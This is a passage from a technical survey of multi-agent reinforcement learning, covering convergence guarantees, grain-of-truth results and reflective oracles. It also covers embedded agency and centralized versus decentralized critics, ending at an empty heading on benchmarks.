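This differs from ordinary independent Q-learning in two ways. First, dividing by π(a | s) compensates for rarely chosen actions. An action with a probability of 0.1 gets a tenth as many updates, each ten times as large, so all the estimates adapt at the same average speed. Second, the state value v is a separate quantity whose step size β shrinks faster than α. The value of the next state is therefore almost fixed relative to the q-estimates, so the agents are nearly playing the same one-shot game repeatedly, and methods for one-shot zero-sum games apply.

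The proof requires that the agents visit every state infinitely often and that the estimates stay bounded. The two agents' estimates don't sum to zero, even though the true payoffs do, but Ozdaglar and colleagues show that discounting shrinks this discrepancy. The state values then end up near their equilibrium values, and a weighted average of each agent's policies ends up near an equilibrium policy. The remaining error is proportional to the temperature.

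They also describe a version, based on fictitious play, in which agents see each other's actions and act at random with probability ε. They bound its error in the state values by

ε · D · (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)²

where D is the sum of the two agents' largest rewards divided by 1 − γ. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 38, although the true values can only lie between −10 and 10. Guessing 0 for every state would never be off by more than 10, and the bound is tighter than that only if the agents explore less than about once in 380 steps.

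Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that the policies produced by decentralized Q-learning may still cycle. Their own algorithm makes the last policy converge, although each agent sees only the state and its own reward. It adds a term to each action's estimated loss that pulls the policy towards uniform play, much as Boltzmann exploration does, and gradually weakens this pull. They measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best replies. In a one-state game, the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

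For stochastic games in which play keeps returning to every state whatever the agents do, the exponent is slightly below 1/9. Without that assumption, Cai and colleagues prove only a weaker form of convergence, in which the average gap in the states the agents visit goes to zero. The gap in each state is calculated as if both players followed an equilibrium from the next step on.

Agents in a team can reach an equilibrium by taking turns to learn, as the guarantee for MA2QL shows, but it may be a poor one. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) gave what they believe is the first proof that independent learners can reach the best joint policy in stochastic teams with random transitions. In their algorithm, all agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase, apart from occasional random actions, so each agent's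 Q-learning faces a stationary MDP. At the end of the phase, each agent scores its current policy using the learned Q-values and compares the score with its best from recent phases. If the score is close to the best, the agent mostly keeps its policy or moves to a best reply. If the score is clearly worse, the agent switches to a random policy much more often.

In the climbing game, agents at (b, b) will eventually both try a during the same phase and learn that a score of 11 is possible. If their score later falls back to 7, they become dissatisfied and start exploring again. For any chosen ε, the agents provably play an optimal joint policy with probability at least 1 − ε if the phases and the memory of past scores are long enough and satisfied agents explore rarely enough.

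The guarantee can require satisfied agents to explore extremely rarely. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealized case in which agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. For two agents in the climbing game that switch to a random policy with probability 0.5 when dissatisfied and 0.001 when satisfied, their formula guarantees optimal play at least 93% of the time. With ten states instead of one, each agent has 59,049 deterministic policies, and a 90% guarantee requires satisfied agents to explore with a probability of about four in a trillion per phase. Real learners may be able to explore much more often than the formula implies, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

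A Markov potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. These games include team games and some games in which agents have different rewards. Each agent's policy gradient is also the gradient of the potential with respect to that agent's policy, so agents that all follow their own gradients are jointly climbing the potential, even though no agent has access to it. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradient comes close to a Nash equilibrium in these games in a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires small step sizes and enough exploration of the states, and it covers the best policy found during training, not necessarily the last one.

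V-learning, a method from 2021, works for general rewards but is not designed to find a Nash equilibrium. Each agent estimates the value of every state, but not of every action, and chooses its actions with a separate low-regret rule for each state. The agents learn fully independently, then use shared random bits to replay a coordinated mixture of their past policies, which is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues conclude from their hardness result that, if PPAD problems are hard, the policies V-learning uses during learning can't have low regret in every game. The coordinated replay is therefore necessary for V-learning's guarantee.

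The table lists the guarantees by type of game. "Last" means the policies that the agents are using at the end.

| Game | Learning rule | What converges | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, with a pure equilibrium | Random search with two rounds of memory | Last joint action | Pure Nash equilibrium |
| One state, any payoffs | Any low-regret rule | Average joint play | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
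| One state, isolated fully mixed equilibrium | Higher-order rule chosen for the game | Last policies, from nearby starts | That Nash equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum, with states | Decentralized Q-learning | State values and average policies | Near a Nash equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum, every state keeps recurring | Shrinking pull towards uniform play | Last policies | Nash equilibrium |
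| Teams and common-interest games | Q-learning in frozen phases | Last policies, with high probability | Best joint policy |
| Markov potential games | Independent policy gradient | Best policies found during training | Near a Nash equilibrium |
| Any rewards, with states | V-learning | Mixture of past policies, using shared random bits | Near a coarse correlated equilibrium |

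## The view that the learner's world model leaves out its co-learners

The two learners in the rock-paper-scissors simulation changed their policies at every step, but the rule for changing them stayed the same. Anyone who knew the rule and the starting policies could have predicted every later policy exactly. The fourth view generalizes this point by treating a partner's learning algorithm as one of the laws of the world, so the partner's learning doesn't change those laws. On this view, the independent learner's predictions go wrong because its model of the world cannot represent a partner that learns.

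### A fixed environment described over histories

Take the matching game again. The partner is now a Q-learner that always plays the action with the higher estimate. Its step size is 0.5, and its estimates start at 0.6 for A and 0.35 for B. Its next action then follows from the learner's moves so far:

| Learner's moves so far | Partner's estimate for A | Partner's estimate for B | Partner's next action |
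|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.35 | A |
| B | 0.3 | 0.35 | B |
| A | 0.8 | 0.35 | A |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.35 | A |
| A, B, B | 0.2 | 0.35 | B |
| B, A | 0.3 | 0.175 | A |

The game has only one state, so a learner that tracks only the state finds that B sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, for no visible reason. A learner that keeps the whole history faces a fixed table of its partner's actions. If the partner explored at random in one round out of ten, the table would contain probabilities instead of actions, but these wouldn't change either.

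The same is true of any game with any number of co-learners whose algorithms stay fixed. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call this fixed object the player's subjective environment. It assigns probabilities to the player's next observation and reward, based on everything the player has seen and done. It can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all players' actions and of the game's responses, then summing over everything the player can't see. The player's own action probabilities depend only on its own history, so they factor out of the sum and cancel. The subjective environment therefore stays the same however the player behaves or learns.

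Using the learner's full history as its state removes the nonstationarity, but the learner can then no longer rely on repeated visits to the same state. Each round of the matching game adds one of four combinations of own action and reward to the history, so after 20 rounds there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories, and the learner has been through one of them. If it kept a Q-table with an entry for every history, it would update each entry at most once. It therefore needs assumptions about how one history resembles another.

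### When the current state is not enough

In 2011, Guillaume Laurent, Laëtitia Matignon and Nadine Le Fort-Piat gave formal conditions under which the world is non-Markovian for an independent learner. The conditions use two ideas. Learning paths diverge when two different histories lead to the same state but leave a co-learner with different policies there. The effects of a co-learner's actions are observable when they change what the learner experiences.

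Let h and h′ be two histories that end in the same state s, and let μ(b | s, h) be the partner's policy after history h. In the notation used earlier, the two conditions together amount to saying that, for some action a and next state s′,

Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) μ(b | s, h) ≠ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) μ(b | s, h′)

or that the same inequality holds for the expected reward. Both sums run over the partner's actions b.

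In the table above, the game is in the same state after the histories "B" and "A, B", and the learner has just played B in both. The partner plays B next in one case and A in the other, and its choice determines the learner's reward. If the partner had finished learning, it would play the same action after both histories. If it were learning an unrelated task, its policy would still change, but the change wouldn't affect the learner's observations or rewards.

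### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner makes its assumptions explicit. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of possible environments, and gives each environment ν in the class a prior weight w(ν). Its prediction for the next observation and reward, written e, is the weighted average

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

where h is the history so far and a is the learner's action. After each step, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

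Independent Q-learning keeps no such weights, but its convergence proof assumes that the environment is a stationary MDP. In Bayesian terms, its hypothesis class contains only stationary MDPs. When the partner also learns, the true environment is outside that class, and more data doesn't change this. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the mistake of treating the environment as stationary as applying an invalid stationarity assumption.

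Suppose a Bayesian learner in the matching game assumes that its partner plays A with a fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values equally likely at first. The partner plays A in 80 of the first 100 rounds, so the learner's estimate is 81/102, or 0.79. The partner then starts to play A only 30% of the time. Because the learner weights old and new rounds equally, its estimate takes another 150 rounds to fall to 0.5.

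The learner could instead consider two hypotheses. The first is that the partner plays A with probability 0.8 in every round. The second, with a prior weight of one in a thousand, is that this probability drops to 0.3 after round 100. Each A the partner plays after that round multiplies the odds of a switch by 0.375, and each B multiplies them by 3.5. If the partner plays three As for every seven Bs, the learner prefers B after about 13 more rounds. A realistic hypothesis class would need a hypothesis for every possible time and size of switch, each with a smaller weight, which would slow the learner down a little.

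A learner's beliefs contain a grain of truth if its prior gives positive weight to the true environment μ, including the other agents' actual strategies. The weighted average can then never fall below the true environment's share of it, so for every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h)

Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(h) / ξ(h)) ≤ ln(1 / w(μ)). The left side is the learner's total log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew the true environment. If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner's extra loss is at most 13.8, however long the interaction lasts, so its forecasts can't stay wrong by a fixed amount forever. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies the stronger result that, with probability 1, the learner's forecast of the entire future approaches the true one.

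As Meulemans and colleagues stress, this argument does not require the environment to be stationary. A hypothesis can be any rule that turns histories into probabilities, including "my partner runs Q-learning with a step size of 0.5".

### The theorem of Kalai and Lehrer

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked in 1993 what happens when every player is a Bayesian of this kind. Their theorem has four conditions:

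- The players repeat the same game forever. After each round, each of them sees what everybody did, and each knows its own payoffs.
- Each player has beliefs about the strategy of every opponent, treats the opponents as independent of one another, and updates by Bayes' rule.
- Each player's strategy maximizes its expected discounted payoff under its own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the strategies the others actually use.

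Then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' behaviour is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

The proof first shows that, because of the grain of truth, each player's forecasts approach the actual course of play, so each eventually plays a best reply to beliefs that experience almost never contradicts. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. The players may still be wrong about what would happen if they did something they never do. The proof then shows that these errors don't matter in a repeated game where everybody sees every action. Suppose player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 would punish it for deviating. There is another strategy for player 2 that matches the real one along the actual path of play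 but does punish the deviation. Player 1's behaviour is a best reply to this other strategy, so the players behave as they would in a genuine equilibrium.

Like the players in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, these players know only their own payoffs, but they remember the whole history. They also need priors that fit one another's strategies, which may be as hard to arrange as knowing one another's payoffs.

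*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that satisfies the condition. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The class contains the strategies π₀, π₁, π₂, … and π_∞. The strategy π_t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever.

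Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide how long to keep cooperating. Cooperating for one more round and then defecting is better than defecting at once exactly when the player assigns a probability above 1/(2γ) to the opponent cooperating in both this round and the next. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 56%. Whatever the player believes, its best reply is to cooperate up to some round and then defect, which is one of the strategies π_t. Both players' beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

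Leike and colleagues note that the best reply is no longer in the class once the class contains tit-for-tat, a natural strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. For instance, a player that has defected once may do best to keep cooperating while its opponent retaliates, in case the opponent plays tit-for-tat. No strategy in the class does this, because the strategies π_t would defect forever and tit-for-tat would defect in response to the retaliation.

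### Why the condition is hard to meet

Adding the missing best reply to the class leads to a regress, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Suppose player 1's best reply isn't among the strategies that player 2 considers possible. Player 2 adds it and gives it some weight. This changes player 2's beliefs, so its own best reply may become a strategy that player 1 doesn't consider possible. Player 1 adds that strategy, which changes player 1's best reply, and so on. The process ends only at a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs over that class.

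The same regress occurs if each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program. Player 1 simulates player 2, which simulates player 1, and so on, so neither program ever stops.

A larger class doesn't help by itself. Suppose the class contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, and some program could learn to predict all of them. An opponent could then run this program on the play so far and do whatever it forecasts as less likely. The opponent's strategy is also a program, so it belongs to the class, but the forecasts keep failing. No program can therefore learn to predict every program. A Bayesian that can predict them all can't itself be a program, so its own strategy is outside the class it has beliefs about. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same gap in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI plans against a weighted mixture of all environments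 that programs can approximate from below, with more weight for simpler ones, but this mixture doesn't include environments that contain another AIXI agent.

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two actions are the same and the other wins if they differ. If both players care only about the current round, a class containing only deterministic strategies can't contain both players' best replies. Suppose it did. Both players would then have a grain of truth, so each would eventually predict the other's next action with near certainty. The matching player would play the action it predicts, making the actions the same, while the other would play the opposite of what it predicts, making them differ, which is a contradiction.

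According to Leike and colleagues, the impossibility results proved by John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) show that no class with a grain of truth can have certain properties all at once.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A program can send questions to an oracle and use the answers. The usual oracles only answer questions about ordinary programs, so a question about a program that uses an oracle needs a stronger oracle, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a single oracle that also answers questions about programs that use it.

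A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T, run on x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may flip coins and may consult the oracle itself. The oracle has to meet these requirements:

1. If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.
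4. If T sometimes runs forever without an output, the oracle may treat the missing probability as belonging to either output, as long as its answers fit together.

The random answers are necessary because a program can contradict whatever the oracle predicts about it. Let T be a program that asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, which is possible because a program can obtain its own source code. T outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

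| Oracle answers yes | T outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | No | No |
| 75% of the time | 25% of the time | No | No |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Any | Yes |
| 25% of the time | 75% of the time | Yes | No |
| Never | Always | Yes | No |

A device that had to give a definite answer would fail here, just as a truthful person cannot consistently call the sentence "this sentence is false" either true or false. The reflective oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, which is the only consistent choice. If T asked about 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 2/3.

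Fallenstein and colleagues proved by a fixed-point argument that an oracle exists that answers every possible question consistently, but their proof doesn't construct it. Leike and colleagues constructed one by successive approximation. They number all the questions, and at stage k an approximate oracle answers the first k, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Running each program in these questions for k steps shows whether the approximation already violates the consistency conditions. A search through approximations that pass this test, each refining the one before, converges to a reflective oracle.

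Leike and colleagues call such an oracle limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses eventually get as close as desired to the right answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is good enough. Even listing the candidates soon becomes infeasible, since there are 729 at stage 3 and about 10³⁰ at stage 10. The construction proves that a program can approximate the oracle in principle, but it isn't a practical algorithm.

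### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies. The class consists of every strategy that a program with coin flips and access to the oracle can carry out. It contains all ordinary computable strategies, because a program can simply ignore the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the authors of the 2016 paper, give a fuller version of the argument:

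1. Any probability that a program in the class assigns to an action can be found by bisection. The oracle's answer for p = 1/2 halves the interval in which the probability lies, the next answer halves it again, and ten answers locate it to within 1/1024.
2. The subjective environment of a player whose opponents belong to the class is a combination of their action probabilities and the rules of the game. If the game is computable, a program with the oracle can therefore estimate this environment too.
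3. A weighted mixture of all strategies in the class is itself in the class, because a program can estimate its probabilities from those of its members. A player can use this mixture as its belief about an opponent.
4. A program can estimate the expected discounted payoff V of each action against these beliefs to any precision.
5. The program has to pick the better action. Estimates can't settle this if two actions α and β are exactly equally good, since a program that refines its estimates until they differ would run forever. It uses the oracle instead. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it constructs a program that outputs α with probability ½(V(α) − V(β) + 1) and asks whether this is greater than 1/2.

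If α is worth 0.62 and β is worth 0.60, the constructed program outputs α with probability 0.51, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses α. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer may be random, but then either action is a best reply. This strategy is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class. The players can therefore have beliefs that cover every strategy in the class, including one another's best replies.

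No program simulates the other player, so the regress doesn't start. Each program instead sends the oracle a description of the other player's program and gets an answer, even if that program consults the oracle about the program that asked. The class need not contain the deterministic best replies that caused the contradiction in matching pennies. The best replies it does contain break ties with the oracle's answers, which may be random.

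Wyeth and colleagues also correct the earlier paper. The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. For these it used Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true, so it explores more than a plain Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues write that, because of this focus on unknown games, the paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximize their expected payoff. They define the class of strategies explicitly and prove that Bayes-optimal players with beliefs over it meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. They also show that, contrary to the earlier paper's claim, the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesians.

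The 2016 construction worked with two symbols, while the new one allows any finite number of actions and observations. It also covers priors whose weights add up to less than 1, such as the usual priors that favour simple programs. With these priors, the mixture may not be a strategy that a program can carry out. A program therefore queries the oracle about its own completed output and uses the answer to fill in the missing probability. The resulting strategy gives every member of the class at least its prior share, which is all that the grain of truth requires.

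The players must all use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that their result makes Nash equilibrium natural only to the extent that supplying a shared oracle is natural. Different reflective oracles can give different answers in ties and for programs that don't halt. A shared oracle therefore coordinates the players' expectations, but it doesn't reveal which strategy an opponent has chosen.

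### Agents that are part of their own model

Meulemans and colleagues connect this to nonstationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They call ordinary model-free learning retrospective because it improves a policy on past data, which works only if the future resembles the past. When other agents are learning, an agent should instead predict how they will change and act on that prediction. Some existing algorithms try to do this by estimating how an agent's actions will influence its co-learners' next updates. But they often assume that the co-learners aren't making the same kind of estimate, which is false when two such agents interact.

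An agent that models its co-learners properly has to model what they expect of it. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that it should treat itself as part of the world it is predicting. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named this idea embedded agency in 2019. The standard theory instead assumes a decoupled agent, which has beliefs about an environment outside itself.

In the embedded version, a hypothesis is a universe λ, which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its observations and rewards. The agent has a prior over universes and updates it when it acts as well as when it observes:

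w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ is the weighted average over all universes, so ρ(a | h) is the probability the agent assigned to its own action before taking it. The agent's choice can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if two agents come from the same base model, one agent's decision to cooperate makes it more likely that the other will too. The two choices may still be causally independent within each universe, since the link is only in the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in.

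The grain-of-truth condition now requires the prior to give enough weight to the true universe, including the agent. This makes the circularity worse. The agent's strategy follows from its prior and planning method, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to contain. If the condition holds, the agent's forecasts of its own actions, its co-learners' actions and everything else converge to the truth.

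Meulemans and colleagues define a new equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions imply about the others, and these beliefs match the actual distribution of play. In the ε-version, they only have to be ε-close to it. The main theorem for repeated games assumes that all agents see all actions, that each agent has a grain of truth, and that each agent gives every history positive probability (otherwise it couldn't calculate what some actions imply). Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium from some finite time on. If agents treat their own policies as unrelated to everyone else's, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

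The result allows behaviour that a Nash equilibrium excludes. Suppose that two identical agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and care only about the current round. Each gives a prior probability of 0.1 to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise expects an opponent with an independently drawn strategy. An agent does best to cooperate once it gives more than 50% probability to facing a copy, because the higher chance of mutual cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting. At first, both defect. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, and this evidence builds up quickly if independent strategies rarely agree for long. For example, 5% of independently drawn strategies might always defect, while half of the remaining ones switch to cooperation in each round.

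| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a drawn strategy defects throughout | Belief that the other is a copy | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If their prior probability for the copy hypothesis were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The learning theorem applies in both cases, so the prior determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

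In games with private observations and unknown rewards, the agents' histories differ, and Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a version of the equilibrium that allows for correlated information. They also show that, in these games, subjective embedded equilibria and ordinary subjective equilibria are mathematically the same. A decoupled agent can also reach mutual cooperation if it gives enough weight to the false hypothesis that its action causes its partner to copy it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's reason for cooperating is easier to justify, because a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it more weight.

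## Whether seeing the other agents in training helps

Nobody can train agents with a reflective oracle, so in practice developers choose between a centralized critic and a decentralized one, which receives only its own agent's observations and actions. Researchers disagree about whether the centralized critic's extra information during training gives the agents better policies.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists the benefits that earlier papers had claimed for centralized critics: faster and more stable training, lower variance, more robust results and easier coordination. It points out that the leading methods had never been compared with decentralized versions of themselves. If the claims are right, a centralized critic should help most where coordination is hard, as in the climbing game, or where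 partners change quickly. Defenders of independent learning expect the final policies to be no better, because each agent still has to act without the extra information.

### The same update on average

An actor's update makes the chosen action more or less likely depending on the value that the critic gives it. Write h and a for the histories and actions of all agents, and hᵢ and aᵢ for those of agent i. With a centralized critic, agent i's average update is

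gᵢ = E[ Q(h, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

The second factor depends only on agent i's own history and action. We can therefore average Q over everything the other agents might have seen and done, and multiply afterwards. That average is

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

which is the value that a decentralized critic learns. The two critics therefore give the actor the same expected update. A decentralized critic averages over the partners while it learns its values, whereas with a centralized critic the averaging happens in the actor, over many updates.

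In the climbing game, a centralized critic learns that (a, a) is worth 11. But when the partner picks at random, the row player's updates for a still average −6.3, which is also the independent learner's estimate. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times. Agents with centralized critics and agents with independent critics both settled on (c, c), worth 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found (a, a). In Claus and Boutilier's earlier experiments, Q-learners moved from (c, c) to (b, b). The actor-critic agents probably stayed at (c, c) because a policy gradient changes an action's probability in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so an action that an agent has almost stopped taking recovers very slowly.

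The proof covers teams with a shared reward, but the averaging step also works when each agent has a critic for its own reward. The proof assumes that the training data come from the current policies and that both critics have already converged to the correct values for those policies. The first assumption excludes MADDPG, which updates its actors using partners' stored actions.

That last assumption removes the problem the centralized critic was meant to solve, because a decentralized critic whose values are always correct is unaffected by drift. A real decentralized critic's values lag behind changes in its partners' policies, as the independent learner's did in the matching game, while a centralized critic's values for the joint actions there stay correct. Lyu and colleagues accept this, and expect centralized critics to be less biased in practice because their learning targets are more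 stable. Under the theorem, then, a centralized critic may speed up learning, but it cannot lead accurate learners to a better joint policy.

### The cost in noise

The second theorem in the 2021 paper is that, with accurate critics, the update from a centralized critic varies at least as much as the update from a decentralized one. Up to a constant factor, the extra variance is

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · |∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)|² ]

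so it grows with how much the value of agent i's action depends on things agent i can't see.

Lyu and colleagues use a breakfast game to show how a centralized critic's values can vary more than a decentralized critic's. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents pick at random, a decentralized critic always gives cereal the value 1.5. A centralized critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on the drink, which has the same mean but a variance of 2.25. COMA's counterfactual baseline turns these two values into advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which lowers the variance to 1, while the decentralized advantage is always 0.5.

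Partners' observations add noise in the same way. In another game from the same paper, each agent has to guess a random bit that only the other agent observes. The team earns 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. If both guess at random, a decentralized critic assigns every guess a value of 0. The centralized critic's values are 10, −10 or 0, with a variance of 50. This variation doesn't help the agents, since neither can observe the bit it has to guess.

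Larger batches reduce this noise. In the matching game, if the partner plays A 30% of the time, the average value over 100 plays of A has a standard error of about 0.05. A centralized critic gives an up-to-date but noisy signal, while a decentralized critic gives a smoother one that lags behind changes in the partners' policies. Which is better depends on how fast the partners change, how much data goes into each update and how many partners there are.

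### Experiments that change only the critic

Lyu and colleagues compared the two designs using the same basic actor-critic algorithm and a grid search for the settings, usually with 20 runs per method. Most of the results are learning curves:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, a game of listening and then opening a door | Centralized critic worse |
| Cleaner, in which agents cover a maze | Centralized critic worse |
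| Antipodal, Cross and Find Treasure, which involve navigation | Some runs with a centralized critic struggled, while decentralized critics converged reliably |
| Capture Target, in which agents must catch a target at the same moment | Centralized critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12 |
| Move Box, in which two agents push a heavy box | Both settled for a reward of 10 instead of 100 |
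| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing and StarCraft | Similar |

Dec-Tiger has two agents and two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The team earns 20 if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. Listening costs 2 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With a centralized critic, the agents learned to open an agreed door without listening, which earns −15 on average. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the centralized critic's noisier updates. To earn the 20 reliably, both agents have to listen for a few steps and then open the same door together, which is hard to learn with a partner whose policy keeps fluctuating.

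This explanation fits the theorem, but the experiments don't establish it in every task. For Capture Target, Lyu and colleagues argue that a larger grid increases only the noise from partners' observations. But a larger grid also gives the critic more situations to learn about and makes the target harder to find, and a centralized critic has a larger input than a decentralized one. The results are strong evidence against the claim that centralized critics are generally more stable, but weaker evidence that decentralized critics are generally better, since the two performed about equally in most tasks.

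### Critics that receive the true state

Many centralized critics receive the simulator's true state instead of the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can make the update wrong on average, as well as noisier. The actor's policy depends on its history, so the correct value for its update is that of the joint history, Q(h, a). A state-based critic learns Q(s, a), which averages over all the histories that might have led to the state s. The two agree on average only if

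Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h) Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over states. Dec-Tiger violates this condition. Suppose the agents listen twice and then open the more promising door. After one round in which both heard the tiger on the right, they can be 97% sure of where it is, and listening again has a value of about 13.9. The state-based value of listening is −16.2 if the tiger is on the right and −16.2 if it is on the left, because it also averages over the start of the episode and over rounds in which the agents heard different things. No weighting of these two numbers gives 13.9. A critic like this can't reward agents for gathering information, since it gives the same value to informed and uninformed agents.

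The bias disappears if each state always produces the same observation and agents act only on their latest one. This explains why it rarely shows up in popular benchmarks. In StarCraft, an agent observes the state with distant units hidden, and those units seldom affect what the agent should do. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics on five StarCraft maps, and the state-based critic did best on most of them. They suggest that the state is a short, clean summary, while the history includes outdated information that the critic has to learn to ignore.

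A critic that receives both the histories and the state is unbiased, although in theory it has even more variance. It did best in Dec-Tiger, Cleaner and a box-pushing task, even though it used settings tuned for the history-based critic. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it as the usual way to include the state. They advise against state-only critics where agents need to gather information, and recommend decentralized critics where centralized training is impractical. They also note that COMA's convergence argument holds only when agents observe the full state.

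### The StarCraft record

The best-known evidence for independent learning comes from SMAC, a set of small StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one combat unit and acts on local observations. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because cooperative multi-agent learning had no standard benchmark. The map names give the team sizes, so "3m" has three marines on each side and "2s3z" has two Stalkers and three Zealots.

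In 2020, most new methods for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge estimated a joint value function during training. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO matched or beat the best of these methods with little tuning. They compared it with several variants and suggested that it may do well because it is robust to some forms of nonstationarity.

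A year later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* reported that PPO's final performance was competitive with that of methods that reuse old data on StarCraft, particle environments, a football simulator and the card game Hanabi. It suggested that researchers had neglected PPO because they believed it needed too much data and because the usual single-agent settings often work badly with several agents.

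These results refuted the idea that good scores on StarCraft require a joint value function. They are weaker evidence about what the critic should see, because independent PPO differs from value factorization methods such as QMIX in its learning algorithm and use of old data as well as its critic's input. MAPPO is a closer comparison, but its critic receives no actions, so the comparison tests whether extra state information helps, not whether seeing the partners' actions does.

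### Benchmarks that agents can solve without looking

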